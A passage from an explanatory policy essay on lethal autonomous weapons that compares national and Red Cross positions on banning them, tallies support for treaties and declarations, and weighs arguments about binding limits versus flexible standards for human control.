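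| | What it would prohibit | Binding rules? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing beyond what the law of war already forbids | No; it proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | Nothing beyond what the law of war already forbids | No |
| China | A narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons | Yes in principle, for that class |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and weapons that target people | Yes, with limits on all others |
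| States that want a treaty | Usually weapons without meaningful human control; many would add weapons that target people | Yes |

China's class of unacceptable weapons is narrow. In a 2022 paper, China described such a weapon as one that is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expected of it. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, an army could avoid the ban by adding an off-switch. The strike cell's drone would also fall outside the ban, even beyond radio range, as long as it attacked only what it classed as launchers and did not learn in flight.

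The Red Cross position, adopted in 2021, would restrict that drone much more. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only in limited areas and periods where no civilians are present. The drone could not be used on a valley road with farm lorries on it. A drone that hunted individual soldiers would be illegal anywhere. Because these limits depend on what a weapon attacks rather than on its stage of human control, they would largely not affect Phalanx at sea. The distinction between objects and people can be hard to apply, because a military object such as a rocket launcher usually has a crew.

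Campaigners count more than 120 states that have called for a treaty, but the Congressional Research Service counts only about 30 that want a pre-emptive ban, which means many would settle for regulation. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a non-binding political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. In November 2025, 156 states supported a UN resolution that urged progress towards negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

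Since the United States and Russia can each block a binding text in Geneva, supporters may end up negotiating elsewhere, as they did for the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter because its opponents would not have to agree to it, but it would not bind them, and they include the states with the most advanced weapons. Wherever it is negotiated, a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably do little about software that recommends targets to people, which is the use of AI behind the most serious recent allegations.

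### The case against binding limits

Opponents of binding limits doubt that anyone could enforce them, because it is hard to verify what a weapon's software does. A state could switch from stage 2 to stage 3 overnight, so a ban might put states that comply at a disadvantage to those that cheat. This is a serious objection to a treaty between rivals, but a weaker one to a domestic law, since Congress can demand the records of its own armed forces. It is also weaker against rules that a state would benefit from following alone, such as a requirement to check targets properly, which also helps an army avoid hitting its own aircraft.

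Opponents also argue that automation can save lives. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that automatic identification and targeting can help weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. If software distinguished launchers from farm lorries better than any available operator in some conditions, a rule requiring the operator's decision could lead to more deaths. However, the claim needs evidence for each use, and public figures such as Maven's accuracy in 2024 do not yet support it for attacks on the ground. A limit could allow for such evidence by permitting a move to a later stage after a tested handover.

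Another objection, made by both Russia and the United States, is that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whoever or whatever chooses the target, and that commanders remain answerable for the weapons they use. Existing law does cover the worst conduct, but it does not clearly settle whether a person must judge each attack, how much that person must know, or who is to blame when a trained model fails in a way that nobody foresaw. The general duty to be careful has also been in force through every change in air defence since Phalanx, so it is unlikely to stop the next one by itself.

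Some experienced officials prefer standards because technology changes faster than treaties. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technologies. He expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons and is not especially worried about another revision. The armed forces do have a strong interest in weapons that work, but a weapon its designers consider reliable can still attack the wrong lorry in terrain they never considered. Horowitz thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law that people are central to decisions about force.

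A vague standard lets a force weaken human control without breaking any rule, announcing the change or asking for approval. Supporters of flexible standards tend to overlook this. A clear ban can fail too, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. But each government had to put the decision to its parliament, explain it to its allies and give six months' notice before it took effect.
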